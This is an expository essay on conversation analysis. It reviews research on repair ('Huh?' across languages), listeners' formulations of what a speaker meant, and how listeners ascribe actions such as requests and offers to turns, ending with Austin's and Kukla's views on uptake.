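Debbie's "You want me to watch him?" works much like a restricted offer, so this format matters for the dispute about meaning. It seems to favour Grice, because a listener who asks "You mean Manhattan?" treats the speaker as having already meant something, and as the person who can say what it was. Defenders of the constitutive claim can reply that people may be wrong about what their own talk of meaning involves, and that a speaker who had nothing definite in mind may adopt the listener's version by saying yes. That is plausible for Chad, but much less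 so for the speakers who said "No", because each had something definite to put in place of the guess.

### Twelve languages

Dingemanse and colleagues tested the common assumption that "the manner in which clarification is accomplished varies crossculturally", for which they cite the anthropologist Elinor Ochs and the linguist Anna Wierzbicka. They used video recordings of relatives and friends talking informally in 12 languages: Cha'palaa (Ecuador), Dutch, English, Icelandic, Italian, Lao, Mandarin, Murrinh-Patha (northern Australia), Russian, Siwu (Ghana), Yélî Dnye (Island Melanesia) and Argentine Sign Language.

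The 48.5 hours of conversation studied contained 2,053 cases of other-initiated repair, or about one every 1.4 minutes. Listeners used all three types (open requests, restricted requests and restricted offers) in every language studied. These types accounted for an average of 92% of cases, and in most of the rest, listeners combined them. In writing, open requests averaged 3.7 characters, restricted requests 10.4 and restricted offers 13.0. The more specific the listener's question was, the shorter the speaker's answer was relative to the original turn, and this pattern did not differ significantly between languages.

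Dingemanse and colleagues derive three principles from these results. One is the principle of specificity, which holds that listeners choose the most specific type of request they can. When nothing obvious had made a turn hard to follow, the estimated probability of an open request was 39%. It rose to 78% if there was noise, and to 76% if people were talking at once or the listener was busy with something else. It fell to 9% if the unclear turn was an answer to a question, perhaps because people who ask questions know roughly what to expect. The same conditions made "Huh?" more likely in all 12 languages.

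The principle of conservation is that a repair takes no more talk than the turn it deals with. The listener's question and the speaker's solution together are about as long as the original turn, because "Huh?" adds very little to the speaker's repetition and "Yeah" adds very little to the listener's guess. The third principle, division of labour, is that listeners do a larger share of the repair as their questions become more specific.

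Dingemanse and colleagues see the listener's choice as altruistic, because saying "Huh?" would be easier. But self-interest could also explain it, since a listener who asks "Who?" gets the missing name sooner and shows that they were paying attention. It is also hard to show that listeners are as specific as they can be, because researchers have little evidence of what a listener caught apart from the question itself. The effect of noise is good evidence because the researchers could code noise separately. The 39% is harder to interpret, because some of those listeners may have missed everything and others may not have bothered to ask a more precise question.

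### Does every language have a "Huh?"

Words for the same thing usually sound different in unrelated languages. For "what", a Russian says something like "shto" and a Cha'palaa speaker says "ti". In *Is “Huh?” a Universal Word?*, Dingemanse, Torreira and Enfield (2013) argue that the interjection people use when they have not caught something is an exception. They found similar forms in 31 languages and studied 196 recorded examples from ten of them in detail. The three annotators who judged the sounds were not separately told which language each came from.

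In all ten languages the word has a single syllable with no final consonant. Its vowel comes from the same small region of the mouth, and only an "h" or a catch in the throat may come before it. The word has the melody of a question. Its pitch rises in eight of the languages and falls in Icelandic and Cha'palaa, as it does in those languages in questions with words like "who" and "what". Acoustic measurements confirmed the annotators' judgements for Spanish and Cha'palaa, the two languages the researchers checked this way.

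Dingemanse, Torreira and Enfield doubt that "Huh?" is an inborn grunt, partly because speakers have to learn the local version. American children use the word erratically at two and a half and reliably by five. People also choose it from several ways of asking, which they can't do with a sneeze, and the researchers know of no precursor in other animals. They concede that the idea that it is innate is "as hard to support as it is to discount".

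They propose instead that conversation has shaped "Huh?" in the same way everywhere, much as life in the sea gave sharks and dolphins similar bodies. The next speaker usually starts within 100 to 300 milliseconds of the previous speaker finishing. A listener who has not followed is under the same time pressure but has no response ready, and so needs a word that takes almost no planning or effort. The mouth is close to its resting position when it makes the vowel of "Huh?", and the questioning melody prompts the other person to speak again.

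Without historical records, nobody can tell whether the word arose many times or descends from one ancient form that these pressures kept from changing. Sign languages offer a partial test, because their users face the same pressures without using sound. In Argentine Sign Language, a signer can begin a repair with a small sign that involves raised eyebrows, which the researchers compare to a questioning tone. By "universal", the researchers mean that they expect every spoken language to have a short, questioning interjection for beginning a repair. Its exact form varies, and a Spanish speaker who heard the Cha'palaa version in a Spanish conversation would probably be confused.

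### How far the comparison reaches

Five of the 12 languages in the larger study are Indo-European, as are five of the ten in the detailed study of "Huh?". The other seven in the larger study all come from different families, and Dingemanse and colleagues used statistical models that allow for shared ancestry. Twelve languages is still a small sample for a claim about all languages, but other work broadly supports it. Moerman, in *The Preference for Self-Correction in a Tai Conversational Corpus*, found that repair in several Tai dialects was organised in the same way as in English. Suzuki (2011), in *Other-Initiated Repair in Japanese*, identified seven formats and found that the basic system resembles the English one. She also found that Japanese adds its own technique, which is to ask speakers to supply a subject or object that the grammar let them leave out.

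The researchers may have found three types everywhere because they were looking for them. They developed the categories together and tested their agreement on a set of English examples. Agreement about English shows that they understood the categories in the same way, but not that a turn they classed as a restricted offer in Siwu does the same job for Siwu speakers. The researchers measured the lengths of speakers' answers automatically, and these followed the same pattern in every language, which provides some reassurance.

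The objection about local norms is the hardest to answer. People may think it rude to question an elder or an employer, and if a listener stays silent for that reason, researchers have no repair to count. The recordings were of relatives and friends, who probably feel freest to ask. Dingemanse and colleagues offer their results as a baseline for research on other settings, which seems right. They have good evidence that people in 12 communities share a set of techniques and use them in similar ways with relatives and friends, but there could still be large differences in who may use them in other settings.

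### Why rates differ

The figure of one repair every 1.4 minutes covers all the ways listeners ask for clarification. *Working with troubles and failures in conversation between humans and robots*, a workshop report, mistakenly gives the same figure, as 84 seconds, for "Huh?" alone. According to the report, around a third of turns in ordinary conversation also involve some kind of adjustment. The two figures don't conflict, because speakers can adjust what they are saying without being asked, and because one figure is a rate per minute while the other is a share of turns.

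How people handle requests for clarification also depends on the setting. When they are face to face, they generally pause what they are doing until they have dealt with the problem. *Conversational repairs on Reddit* reports that users of the discussion website often begin repairs that nobody completes. Someone asked "What do you mean?" on a website can just leave, but in person they would have to ignore the question openly. Counting the questions on Reddit would therefore overstate how often people there clear anything up.

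Any count also depends on how researchers treat turns that look like requests for clarification but are about something else.

### Disagreement, disbelief and manners

People who ask "What?" may have heard perfectly well. Schegloff and colleagues observe that speakers regularly use and understand such turns as "pre-disagreements", or signs that the listener is about to disagree. An exchange they print to illustrate "When?" shows how this can happen. One person says that a girl "wouldn't behave for anything". The other asks "When?", learns that it was when they went to camp, and says, "She behaved okay." The first speaker then asks, "She did?" This can hardly be a problem of hearing, because the question shows that the speaker caught the claim. The other person answers, "Yeah. She could've been a lot worse," which confirms the claim but retreats slightly from "okay".

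Sometimes the answer shows that the speaker took the question as a challenge. In one exchange, a person suggests that another come over to talk, and the other says, "'Talk', you mean get drunk don't you." The first person asks "What?" and the other replies "It's Saturday", giving a reason for the remark instead of repeating it.

The trouble may not be about understanding. Albert and de Ruiter (2018), in *Repair*, discuss a child who leaves out "please" when making a request. The mother questions the request, then grants it when the child asks again. Suzuki analyses a long exchange that starts when someone gets an actor's name wrong. The participants then negotiate which of them knows more about him and is the keener fan.

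Albert and de Ruiter add, citing Schegloff, that there seems to be no systematic link between the kind of trouble and the form of the question. A speaker who hears "What?" therefore has to decide whether to talk louder, explain, give a reason or back down. Researchers who count clarification requests also have to judge what each question was for, without being able to ask the listener.

### Could there be language without repair?

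Dingemanse and Enfield (2024), in *Interactive repair and the foundations of language*, argue that repair is foundational to the resilience, complexity and flexibility of human language. They connect it with two properties they regard as central to language, reflexivity and accountability. Reflexivity means that people can use language to communicate about language, as when someone asks "Who?" about a word another speaker has just used. Accountability means that people use language to enforce social norms in public, as the mother did over "please". They also describe repair as a fallback that is always available.

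Evidence that people everywhere begin a repair every minute or two suggests that ordinary conversation depends on repair, but it does not establish that language could not exist without it. People can understand a letter from someone who has died, although they learned their language in conversations where they could ask questions. A cautious reading is that repair made it possible for languages to develop and for children to learn them, and that fluent adults can then manage without it for a while.

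Comparison with other animals might help to test the stronger claim. In 2015 Dingemanse and colleagues wrote that no other animal communication system appeared to have a comparable way of resolving trouble interactively. Researchers have since looked for repair and negotiation among chimpanzees (*When grooming stalls*). An animal that repeats a gesture after getting no response is retrying its own signal. The exchange would count as other-initiated repair only if the animal's partner indicated that it had not understood something.

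Homesigns are gesture systems that deaf people create when they have no access to an established sign language. In *Interactive Repair in Homesign Reveals the Theory-of-Mind Abilities*, Planer and Reed argue that repair in homesign reveals abilities to reason about other minds that may well have driven the evolution of language. Homesigners show that people can repair misunderstandings without first learning a full language from others. But because homesigners are modern humans, they are less direct evidence of what our ancestors could do before any language existed.

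Computer models suggest a more modest role for repair. *Incorporating Interaction in Models of Language Use* describes simulations in which a listener who has trouble with an utterance can prompt the speaker to repeat or clarify it. The listener may then need less reasoning to work out what the speaker meant. For example, someone who can ask "Who?" does not have to consider every person the speaker might be talking about.

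## What happens when a listener puts the speaker's point into words?

Listeners can restate a speaker's point even when they have understood it. For example, a clinical psychologist hears a man describe losing his job after twenty years and says, "So you found it very difficult to adjust." A listener who asks "Who?", by contrast, has usually missed something.

When a listener puts the speaker's point into words, conversation analysts call it a formulation. In *On formal structures of practical action*, Garfinkel and Sacks (1970) used the term for any remark in which people spell out what they are doing in a conversation, for instance by summarising it or pointing out that someone has broken a rule. In *Formulations as conversational objects*, Heritage and Watson (1979) narrowed it to a listener's statement of what the other person has said, which that person is then expected to confirm or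 deny. Most conversation analysts now use the narrower sense, according to Deppermann's *The Study of Formulations as a Key to an Interactional Semantics* (2011). A formulation can cover a single word, as in "You mean Manhattan?", or a whole story.

The psychologist stated the gist of what the man had said. A listener can also state the upshot, or what seems to follow from it. In one of Heritage and Watson's examples, an interviewer asks whether the interviewee would take similar action again, and the interviewee says they have never hesitated to act "where freedom is being abused". The interviewee does not mention the law or unions in this answer, but the interviewer replies that there might be another occasion, then, on which "you will use the law against unions".

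### A summary, line by line

A listener who formulates, or puts the speaker's point into words, preserves part of what the speaker said, deletes the rest and transforms what is kept. Kurhila and Radice (2023), in *Formulation*, illustrate this with another of Heritage and Watson's examples, an interview with a woman titled "Slimmer of the Year". After she talked about her past for several lines, the interviewer said, "You really were prepared to commit suicide because you were a big fatty."

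| What she said, in order | What the interviewer did with it |
|---|---|
| She had "a shell" that protected her, but sometimes things crept through and she realised how awful she felt | Deleted the protection and the feeling, and turned the shell into "a big fatty" |
| People took her for older than she was, and at college she looked "a matronly fifty" | Deleted her age, and turned "matronly" into "a big fatty" |
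| She was completely alone one weekend | Deleted it |
| She "almost jumped in the river" | Preserved it, as being "prepared to commit suicide" |
| Life had nothing to offer and she "had had enough" | Merged it into "commit suicide" |

The interviewer also added the word "because". The woman had described how she looked and then how she nearly jumped, but had not said that one was the reason for the other. She had not directly mentioned her weight in these lines either.

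She answered, "Yes, because", and went on to say that she saw nothing in life to look forward to. Kurhila and Radice treat this as immediate agreement, after which she continues her story. But the reason she gives is hopelessness, not her size, so she may have been confirming that she was close to suicide while replacing the interviewer's explanation with her own.

### Why "yes" is the easier answer

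The interviewer made a statement, yet the woman treated it as something to confirm. The linguist William Labov proposed a rule that explains this. If one person makes a statement about something only the other person knows about, the other hears it as a request for confirmation. Here, only the woman knew how close she had come to jumping.

Denying a formulation is harder than confirming it. Listeners present their version as something the speaker has more or less said already, often by starting with "so". A speaker who says "yes" can go on, but one who says "no" has to explain what is wrong with a summary of their own words. *Formulations in psychotherapy* (Antaki, 2008) includes an example of a client trying to avoid an open denial. He says that when a relationship ended he reacted with something like anger, instead of thinking "poor me". The therapist says, "So you don't feel rejected."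 The client is silent for a second and coughs. Then he says "no, no", as if agreeing, weakens this to "not badly", and admits that he did feel rejected at first.

The interviewee who had talked about freedom did reject the interviewer's version, but only mildly: "Not necessarily against unions". The denial also kept the interviewee talking about unions, the subject the interviewer had introduced. Some formulations invite a "no". Kurhila and Radice mention that Weiste and Peräkylä found therapists exaggerating what a client had said, apparently so that the client would disagree.

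### Who gets to summarise

In 1985 Heritage wrote that people formulate fairly rarely in ordinary conversation. He found the practice common in institutional talk meant for an audience, where the questioner does most of it. Antaki points out that the twenty or so examples in Heritage and Watson's early papers all came from institutions. Paul Drew later searched a collection of ordinary telephone calls and found comparatively few formulations beginning with "so".

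News interviewers can use formulations to restate an answer more clearly for the audience while still appearing impartial. If they responded with "oh" instead, they would seem to accept the answer as news. Heritage also described a bolder kind of formulation, in which the interviewer pushes the interviewee's position to an extreme to make it more newsworthy. Roca-Cuberes (2014), in *Conversation analysis and the study of social institutions*, similarly found that television interviewers use formulations to clarify, transform or challenge what interviewees say.

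Therapists put a client's point into words to turn the conversation towards matters that therapy can deal with. Antaki discusses a case from Ian Hutchby's research on counselling for children whose parents are separating. A girl, Jenny, says that her mother gets her father to listen by shouting, and that her mother shouts really loudly "cuz she's a teacher". The counsellor says, "So she's good at sort of shouting", and compares this to being a teacher. Antaki reads Jenny's remark as an innocent explanation, since teachers do shout, and thinks she was moving on to what the voice sounded like. The counsellor's version brings the conversation back to Jenny's mother and raises the question of why her mother shouts like a teacher at home.

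Clinicians also formulate when they take a history. Antaki, Barnes and Leudar argue in *Diagnostic formulations in psychotherapy* (2005) that these formulations sharpen the client's account so that it supplies what the professional needs to know about history and symptoms. The man who lost his job said that he found it very hard and didn't "get on with that". The psychologist put this as "difficult to adjust", which fits a psychological concept better than the man's own words did.

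A summary can also leave out a symptom. A man with a diagnosis of schizophrenia tells a psychologist about a voice that is "very nasty" and "menacing". She replies, "So it's not long sentences then, is it", and adds that the voice says the odd word and repeats it. He mentions hitting someone and losing his temper, then says that he writes things down. She replies, "So you've been doing a lot of writing down." Antaki thinks she is leaving the nastiness of the voice for a later stage because this is an introductory session. But a colleague who read only her summaries would not learn that the voice is frightening.

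Professionals and clients have different rights when it comes to formulations. Deppermann observes that clients have to confirm formulations but do not have to provide them. The client is the authority on what happened, while the professional decides how to categorize it. Professionals also use formulations to close a topic and fix its outcome, and later talk builds on the version the client confirmed. Drew found that in industrial negotiations, one side may restate the other's position in a way that serves its own interests.

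The transcripts are good evidence of what the professionals deleted and added, because they contain both versions, but weaker evidence of why they did so. The psychologist may have been managing the session, as Antaki suggests, or she may just have wanted to know how long the sentences were.

### Confirming a hint

Speakers usually confirm a listener's formulation of their point with "yeah" or "that's right", but Schegloff, in *Confirming Allusions* (1996), noticed that they sometimes repeat the listener's words instead. In a telephone call between two sisters-in-law, Rita says that she and her husband went to the movies in Millbrae, "which is over past Burlingame". Evelyn remarks that this is far away, and Rita says, "That's far away." Rita had suggested a long trip by placing Millbrae beyond another town, but had not said it was far. Schegloff argues that her repeat confirms both that Millbrae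 is far away and that she had already conveyed this without saying it, whereas "yeah" would have confirmed only the distance.

He collected about 60 such cases. In one, the novelist Susan Shreve tells a radio interviewer that she started writing children's books for "entirely practical reasons". The interviewer says "Making money", and Shreve repeats "Making money", then adds "that practical reason", which explicitly links her reply to her earlier hint. Marcia likewise repeated Tony's word when he said "Stolen" about the top of their son's car.

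Schegloff explains why a repeat suits this purpose. When two people start talking at once, the one who continues often begins again with the same words to show that this is what they were already saying. A speaker who repeats a listener's summary likewise claims to have been saying that already, even though the listener chose the words.

An exchange at a farmers' market supports his account because it includes both kinds of confirmation. A customer tells a plant seller that one of three plants has died. The seller says, "The other ones are doing well", and the customer repeats the whole sentence. The seller then says that the plants were all in the same area, and the customer says, "Same thing, yeah." By saying that one plant had died, the customer had implied that the others were alive, but had not implied anything about where the plants were.

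People also seem to avoid repeating a listener's words when they do not want to admit that they were hinting at something. Michael has been teasing his friend Shane for bringing back a tiny drink for them to share. Shane says he told the server it was for two people, but the server refused to give him more. Michael says the server is "getting a little cheap". Shane starts to repeat this but hesitates just before "cheap" and says "tight" instead. On Schegloff's analysis, a full repeat would have implied that Shane told the story in order to blame the server, and changing the word leaves that accusation to Michael.

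The account is harder to test when a speaker hints at something and then confirms it with an ordinary "yes". One woman describes a trip to Mariposa, and her friend replies that she herself went up to Red Bluff. The first woman says, "You went up further then", and the friend says "Yes." Schegloff suggests that a repeat would have sounded like one-upmanship. This is plausible, but nothing else in the transcript supports it, and he acknowledges that such cases are weaker evidence than Shane's change of course.

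### What a confirmation proves

A speaker may confirm a summary because it matches what they meant. But they may also be adopting a point that had not occurred to them, or they may think the summary is wrong but find it awkward to say so.

For some purposes, it doesn't matter why a speaker confirms a listener's version of her point. At a 1994 hearing in the murder case against O. J. Simpson, the prosecutor said that the papers she had given the defence listed all the evidence her office had. The judge asked, "So you are saying there is no ski mask?" The prosecutor replied, "There is no ski mask." From then on others could hold her to that statement, whether or not she had been thinking of the mask when she described the papers.

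A speaker who repeats the listener's summary, rather than saying "yeah", claims to have been making that point all along. This looks like better evidence of a match, but the claim may be mistaken. Schegloff says it stands in an "indeterminate relation" to whatever lay behind the earlier talk. He allows that a listener's summary may show speakers something they had been doing without realising it. He also quotes the journalist Lance Morrow, who said he noticed some of the allusions in his own writing only afterwards and decided to leave them in.

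The speaker's words before the summary are therefore more useful. Before Tony said "Stolen", Marcia had already explained "ripped off" by saying that somebody had helped themselves. So she already had theft in mind, and her confirmation matched what she had meant earlier.

A speaker's acceptance of a summary is also more convincing if the speaker has shown a willingness to reject one. In another telephone call, two women both looking for work in the film industry exchange greetings, and one says emphatically that she is well. Her friend says that she sounds as if she has a job. "No I don't", the first woman replies. "Oh, you're not that well", says her friend, and the first woman answers, "I'm not that well." She had just rejected one summary without difficulty, so she probably didn't accept the next merely to avoid an awkward moment.

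Timing can show that a "yes" agrees to less than it seems to. Jenny says "Yeh" while the counsellor is midway through the word "shouting", before the comparison with being a teacher. The pause before the client's "no, no" suggests he had trouble agreeing, although he may also have been working out how he felt.

What speakers add after agreeing is harder to interpret. *A review of conversational practices in psychotherapy*, by Vehviläinen, Peräkylä and colleagues, describes research on how clients respond when therapists openly offer their own interpretations. Some clients only acknowledge the interpretation or briefly agree, while others support it with further experiences of their own. Adding these experiences is good evidence that a client understands and accepts the interpretation. It does not show that the client already saw things that way, since therapists often hope to change the client's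 view.

To separate the explanations more reliably, researchers would need evidence from outside the conversation. They could ask speakers to write down their main point privately before anyone summarised it, and then have listeners offer different summaries of the same account. If speakers confirmed summaries that contradicted their notes, they would not be reporting that the summary matched what they had meant. If they did so more often with a doctor than with a friend, the difficulty of rejecting a doctor's summary would be a likely reason. If they later used the listener's version with someone else, they had probably adopted it.

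Without such evidence, a bare "yes" such as Chad's answer to Debbie can be impossible to interpret.

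## Who decides what a turn was doing?

When Chad asked Debbie, "Are you going to be free from 1:30 to 2:30?", she understood the words but had to judge whether he was asking about her afternoon or asking for a favour. Conversation analysts call this action ascription, which means treating a turn as doing a particular thing, such as requesting, complaining or inviting.

### One sentence, several actions

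A sentence like "Well I have to be here till six" can do different things depending on what it follows, as Levinson (2012) points out in *Action Formation and Ascription*. After "When are you coming?" it answers a question, after "Could you come over now?" it refuses a request, and after "How about lunch together?" it declines an invitation. What a silence conveys also depends on what came before it. When a caller asks whether someone will be in the office on Monday, a two-second silence suggests that the answer is no. When a mother asks her child the time, a three-second silence suggests that the child can't read the clock, and she asks, "Now what number's that?"

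Many researchers call the listener's task "action recognition". Levinson prefers "ascription" because "recognition" implies that every action has a correct identity, whereas he thinks the process is fallible and negotiable. For him, an ascription is what the next speaker's response reveals, and if nobody corrects it, it becomes a joint understanding that is good enough to go on with. This sounds close to the constitutive claim, but Levinson also mentions Schegloff's point that people sometimes get an action plainly wrong, as Russ did with his mother's question about the meeting, and that others can usually work out why. That would be hard to explain if turns had no objective features that mark what they are doing.

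Speakers can convey several things in one turn. Someone who greets you brusquely may be letting you know that they are annoyed, but you are still expected to greet them back. Levinson therefore uses "action" only for a turn's main job, which is whatever the next speaker has to deal with for the response to count as adequate. A turn can have more than one main job. In one exchange, a person asks "What are you doing?" and the other replies, "Well, we're just going out. Why." The first part answers the question, and "Why" deals with the invitation the question seemed to be leading up to.

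In another of Levinson's examples, a girl called Virginia tells her mother that ten dollars would be a good allowance. Her mother asks, "Ten dollars a week?" Virginia treats this as a request for clarification and says "Mm hm". Her mother then asks, "Just to throw away?" With her first question, the mother was also giving Virginia a chance to justify the amount, and preparing to turn her down if she couldn't.

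Levinson explains such cases by what he calls projects, or plans of action that a person pursues over several turns. The other person may not see the plan at first. In one example, Leslie telephones Mary, whose husband has apparently lost his job, and says she hopes Mary doesn't mind her getting in touch. She talks about friends in Bristol who had the same experience, and eventually says that people there find positions in the printing and paper industry. Mary says "Oh I see" just before Leslie offers her the address. Mary could tell much earlier that Leslie was leading up to something, but she could not have said what. So a researcher may be unable to explain properly which action one of Leslie's early turns performed without mentioning what she was leading up to.

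### How early can a listener tell?

People need over 600 milliseconds to plan and produce even the shortest reply, which is far longer than the usual gap between turns. So they must start planning while the other person is still talking, and they need some idea of what that person is doing with the turn before they have heard all of it.

Gisladottir, Chwilla and Levinson (2015), in *Conversation Electrified*, studied how early listeners form an idea of what a turn is doing. They wrote 126 short Dutch sentences and put each after three different opening lines. For example, "I have a credit card" answers the question "How are you going to pay for the ticket?" After "I can lend you money for the ticket", it declines an offer. After "I don't have any money to pay for the ticket", it is a pre-offer, a remark that leads up to an offer. Speakers recorded the sentences from a list, without the opening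 lines, and the researchers used the same recording in all three dialogues, so listeners could not identify the action from the words or tone of voice alone.

Forty-four people listened to the dialogues while researchers recorded electrical activity from their scalps. After each dialogue, the listener chose whether the second speaker had been answering, offering or declining. The 42 listeners with usable data chose correctly 96.6% of the time.

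Brain responses to pre-offers began to differ from responses to plain answers about 200 milliseconds into the sentence, and responses to declinations began to differ at about 400 milliseconds. The last word ("credit card" is one word in Dutch) began 490 milliseconds into the sentence on average and produced no further difference between declinations and answers. Pre-offers did differ from declinations again, between 600 and 1,000 milliseconds after the last word began. Gisladottir and colleagues think this is because an offer calls for acceptance or refusal, so the listener can recognise a refusal before hearing the reason. People can respond to a complaint about money in many ways, so a listener may need the whole sentence to see that the speaker is about to offer help.

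By 200 milliseconds listeners were processing the sentence differently, but they may not yet have identified the action. Some of the difference could come from the opening lines. *Linguistic signs in action* (2023), a review of research on the brain and speech acts, describes a reanalysis of the same data, which found that after an offer, brain activity already differed before the second speaker began. The listeners also knew the three labels in advance, so the task may have produced the effects. However, Gisladottir and colleagues report that the main effects recurred in a follow-up experiment with true-or-false questions and no labels, which makes this less likely.

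The listeners' accuracy matters more for who decides. Each dialogue stopped after the sentence about the credit card or its equivalent, so nobody responded to it, yet outsiders agreed almost perfectly about what the speaker was doing. The wording and the previous turn can therefore be enough to identify an action, at least in dialogues written to be clear. Chad's question is harder to interpret because he was starting something new. As Levinson notes, a turn that opens a sequence gives the listener fewer clues than one that responds to something, so the listener has to rely more on the turn's design.

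### Asking and telling

Listeners can't tell from grammar alone what a speaker is doing. Languages have only a handful of sentence types, such as questions and imperatives, while Levinson counts over a hundred kinds of action. But speakers do choose their wording to suit the response they can expect, which is especially clear in requests.

Curl and Drew (2008), in *Contingency and Action*, compared two ways of asking for something in recorded telephone calls. People talking to family and friends mostly used forms like "Can you" or "Could you", while people who rang a doctor outside office hours most often began with "I wonder if". Curl and Drew argue that speakers choose between these forms according to entitlement and contingency, rather than because they are more formal with doctors.

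Entitlement is the right that speakers claim to make a request and have it granted. Contingency is how far they treat the outcome as depending on circumstances that might prevent the other person from granting it. One caller says to the doctor, "Hello, I wonder if you could give me some advice." The caller claims little entitlement and treats the request as highly contingent, since the doctor may decide that the problem does not need attention at that hour. By contrast, a mother who points at her eight-year-old daughter's plate and says, "C'you eat your broccoli please," claims high entitlement, and very little could prevent the girl from complying, because the broccoli is in front of her. The daughter, Daisy, starts cutting it up.

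The second example comes from *Directives* (Craven and Potter, 2010), which extended this analysis to speakers who do not ask at all, using 28 mealtimes in British families with young children. When five-year-old Carol struggles with a tortilla, fifteen-year-old Angela tells her, "Hold it with two hands", and raises her own hands to demonstrate. She says nothing about whether Carol can or wants to. Craven and Potter conclude that a directive is a different action from a request, not just a blunter one. A directive makes only compliance relevant, whereas the recipient of a request has to accept it before carrying it out and can therefore refuse, as Daisy's mother does when Daisy asks for more cheese.

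The entitlement speakers claim may not match the facts. Curl and Drew mention people who rang the doctor about problems that seem serious but did not treat them as serious. One of these calls was about an 83-year-old who had kept down no food or drink for more than three days. Other callers portrayed their problem as needing a doctor and worded their requests accordingly. So the wording is good evidence of how speakers present their situation, but weaker evidence of what the situation is.

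Who knows what, and who has the right to decide, can also override the form of a sentence, as in Labov's rule about statements that only the listener can confirm. *Action formation and its epistemic (and other) backgrounds* (Heritage, 2013) reviews arguments for this view. Heritage adds that the form usually agrees with the participants' relative positions, so it is still a fairly reliable guide to what a turn is doing.

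### Getting help without asking

People often get what they want without making a request. In one of Levinson's examples, a caller says, "I was just ringing up to ask if you were going to Bertrand's party." The other person says yes, adds "I thought you might be", and asks, "Would you like a lift?" The caller replies, "Oh I'd love one."

A recipient can refuse a speaker in the same way. D tells M that her car has stalled and that she is up in the Glen. She says she doesn't know if it's possible, but she has to open up the bank in Brentwood. M replies, "Yeah, and I know you want-", breaks off, and says she would, except she has to leave in about five minutes. M is declining to give D a lift, although D has not asked for one.

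Levinson follows Schegloff in thinking that people would rather receive an offer than make a request, and so try to elicit offers. Curl and Drew consider the evidence for this "at least equivocal". A person who makes an offer may simply have seen what the other wanted.

In *Recruitment*, Kendrick and Drew (2016) put all these practices on one continuum. Explicit requests are at one end. The middle contains practices that lead others to offer help, such as reporting a difficulty, saying "oops" or visibly searching for something. D's remarks about her car belong there. At the other end, people see that someone is about to need help and provide it before there is any sign of trouble, as when they move a chair out of someone's path. The continuum has no obvious point where requests stop, so it can be hard to say whether a turn was "really" a request.

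The same problem arises in other languages. *Getting Others to Do Things* (Floyd, Rossi and Enfield, 2020) collects comparable studies of how speakers of eight languages recruit each other's help, based on recordings of everyday life. Rossi and colleagues (2023) reported that people in these communities signalled a need for help with something small about once every two minutes. Others helped about seven times as often as they refused, and they usually gave a reason when they refused. About one attempt in ten got no response.

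These studies establish that speakers design turns with a response in view, sometimes in the middle of a sentence. Emma, one of Levinson's speakers, starts to say "Why don't we" and changes it to "Why don't I take you and Mom up there to Coco's someday for lunch", which turns a proposal into an invitation. Nobody else speaks before she makes the change, so no response can explain it. She evidently thinks her wording affects whether she is proposing or inviting, and her listener can use it to tell which she is doing.

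None of this shows that the response creates the action. If anything, the study of requests suggests otherwise, because a speaker who chooses "I wonder if" over "Can you" must already be doing something that one form suits better. A defender of the constitutive claim can reply that the speaker is only making a bid, and that the listener's response determines whether it succeeds. That is plausible for D, who left M to decide whether to treat her trouble as a request, but less plausible for Angela and the tortilla.

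### Do people classify actions at all?

In contrast to the picture so far, Enfield and Sidnell (2017) argue in *The Concept of Action* that listeners can respond to a turn without first labelling it a "request" or an "invitation". On their account, listeners can work out an appropriate next move from the details of what the speaker said and did in that situation. People use labels for actions mainly when they talk about conduct, for instance to complain about it or to defend themselves.

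M's reply about the stalled car fits this proposal. She had to realise that D wanted a lift and consider whether she could provide one. Classifying D's turn as a request, a hint or a report of bad luck would not have helped her.

Levinson's account gives categories a larger role. Different kinds of turn call for different responses, so listeners must be sensitive to the kind of turn to know what should come next. He also thinks a child could learn a limited stock of such actions, though the projects they serve are unlimited. But he does not define the stock by the words people have for the actions. Speakers of Yélî Dnye, in Island Melanesia, have a type of joke in which one person alludes to a blunder by the other's father-in-law and the other replies in kind. They have no name for this joke, and no words for promises, offers or threats.

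Levinson's test for an action excludes some of what conversation analysts have discovered. When Schegloff found that speakers confirm an allusion by repeating the listener's words, he wondered how many other unknown actions there might be. Levinson doubts that confirming an allusion this way is a separate action, because it is not clear that a repeat calls for a different next turn than a plain "yes" does.

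The brain recordings do not settle the dispute. Listeners could sort the sentences into answers, offers and refusals when the researchers gave them those categories. This shows that people can classify actions, but not that they do so whenever they reply to someone. The follow-up without labels is more relevant, but Enfield and Sidnell can accept its result too, since it may reflect differences in how the sentence fitted the opening lines.

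People certainly classify actions when something has gone wrong. Portia told her sister, "I'm not asking you to come down", which names an action in order to deny it. Deppermann and Haugh (2022), in *Action Ascription in Interaction*, collect studies of how participants ascribe actions, including cases where they display and use inferences about each other's intentions. Enfield and Sidnell could say that Portia was accounting for her conduct, which is where they expect people to label actions. Levinson could say that Agnes must have taken her earlier turn as some kind of action before Portia had anything to deny. Both points are probably right, because the dispute is partly about how much a listener must do to count as classifying.

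Whichever side is right, researchers still have to name the actions in adjacency pairs to describe them, and Levinson admits that they identify those actions largely from their own knowledge as members of society. He calls this the "soft underbelly" of conversation analysis. If Enfield and Sidnell are right, researchers may be using some categories of action that the people they recorded did not use.

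The dispute also bears on the constitutive claim. If M never classified D's turn, her response could not have made it a request rather than a hint. Her response did settle that D had raised the matter of a lift and would not get one.

### Austin and the need for uptake

The philosopher J. L. Austin's *How to Do Things with Words* (1962) drew attention to what people do in speaking, such as promising and warning. He called these illocutionary acts and distinguished them from the effects that a speaker has on others, such as alarming them. Austin gave the listener a role, but Goodwin and Heritage complain that the philosophers who followed him worked with isolated sentences and so lost the connection between action and interaction.

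Austin held that an illocutionary act is not fully successful without what he called uptake. I have not warned you unless you hear what I say and take it in a certain way. By uptake he generally meant that the listener understands both the meaning of the words and their force, such as whether they are a warning or an order. He thought some acts require more than this. If I say "I bet you sixpence", there is no bet until you accept.

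This is compatible with much of what Grice said. On Grice's analysis, a man who shouts "Bull!" to somebody out of earshot means something by it because he has the right intentions, but on Austin's view he has not warned anyone. The listener's understanding helps determine whether the act succeeds, but it need not affect which act the speaker was trying to perform.

The philosopher Marina Sbisà has developed Austin's idea in a more social direction. On her account, illocutionary acts change what people are entitled or obliged to do. A promise, for example, gives the other person a claim on the speaker, and an order obliges the recipient to carry it out. These changes depend on the participants' agreement, which is usually tacit. If a listener responds to a remark as a promise and the speaker doesn't object, both can go on as though the speaker had made a commitment. In the same way, Chad's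 "Yeah" gave Debbie reason to expect him to bring the boy.

*Performative Force, Convention, and Discursive Injustice* (Kukla, 2014) gives the listener more power. Kukla imagines Celia, a manager in a factory where nearly all the workers are men. She has the authority to give orders and words them in the usual way. Because she is a woman, the workers take her to be making requests, and think her rude for making them so bluntly. According to Kukla, the workers' uptake makes what she said a request, even though she meant it as an order.

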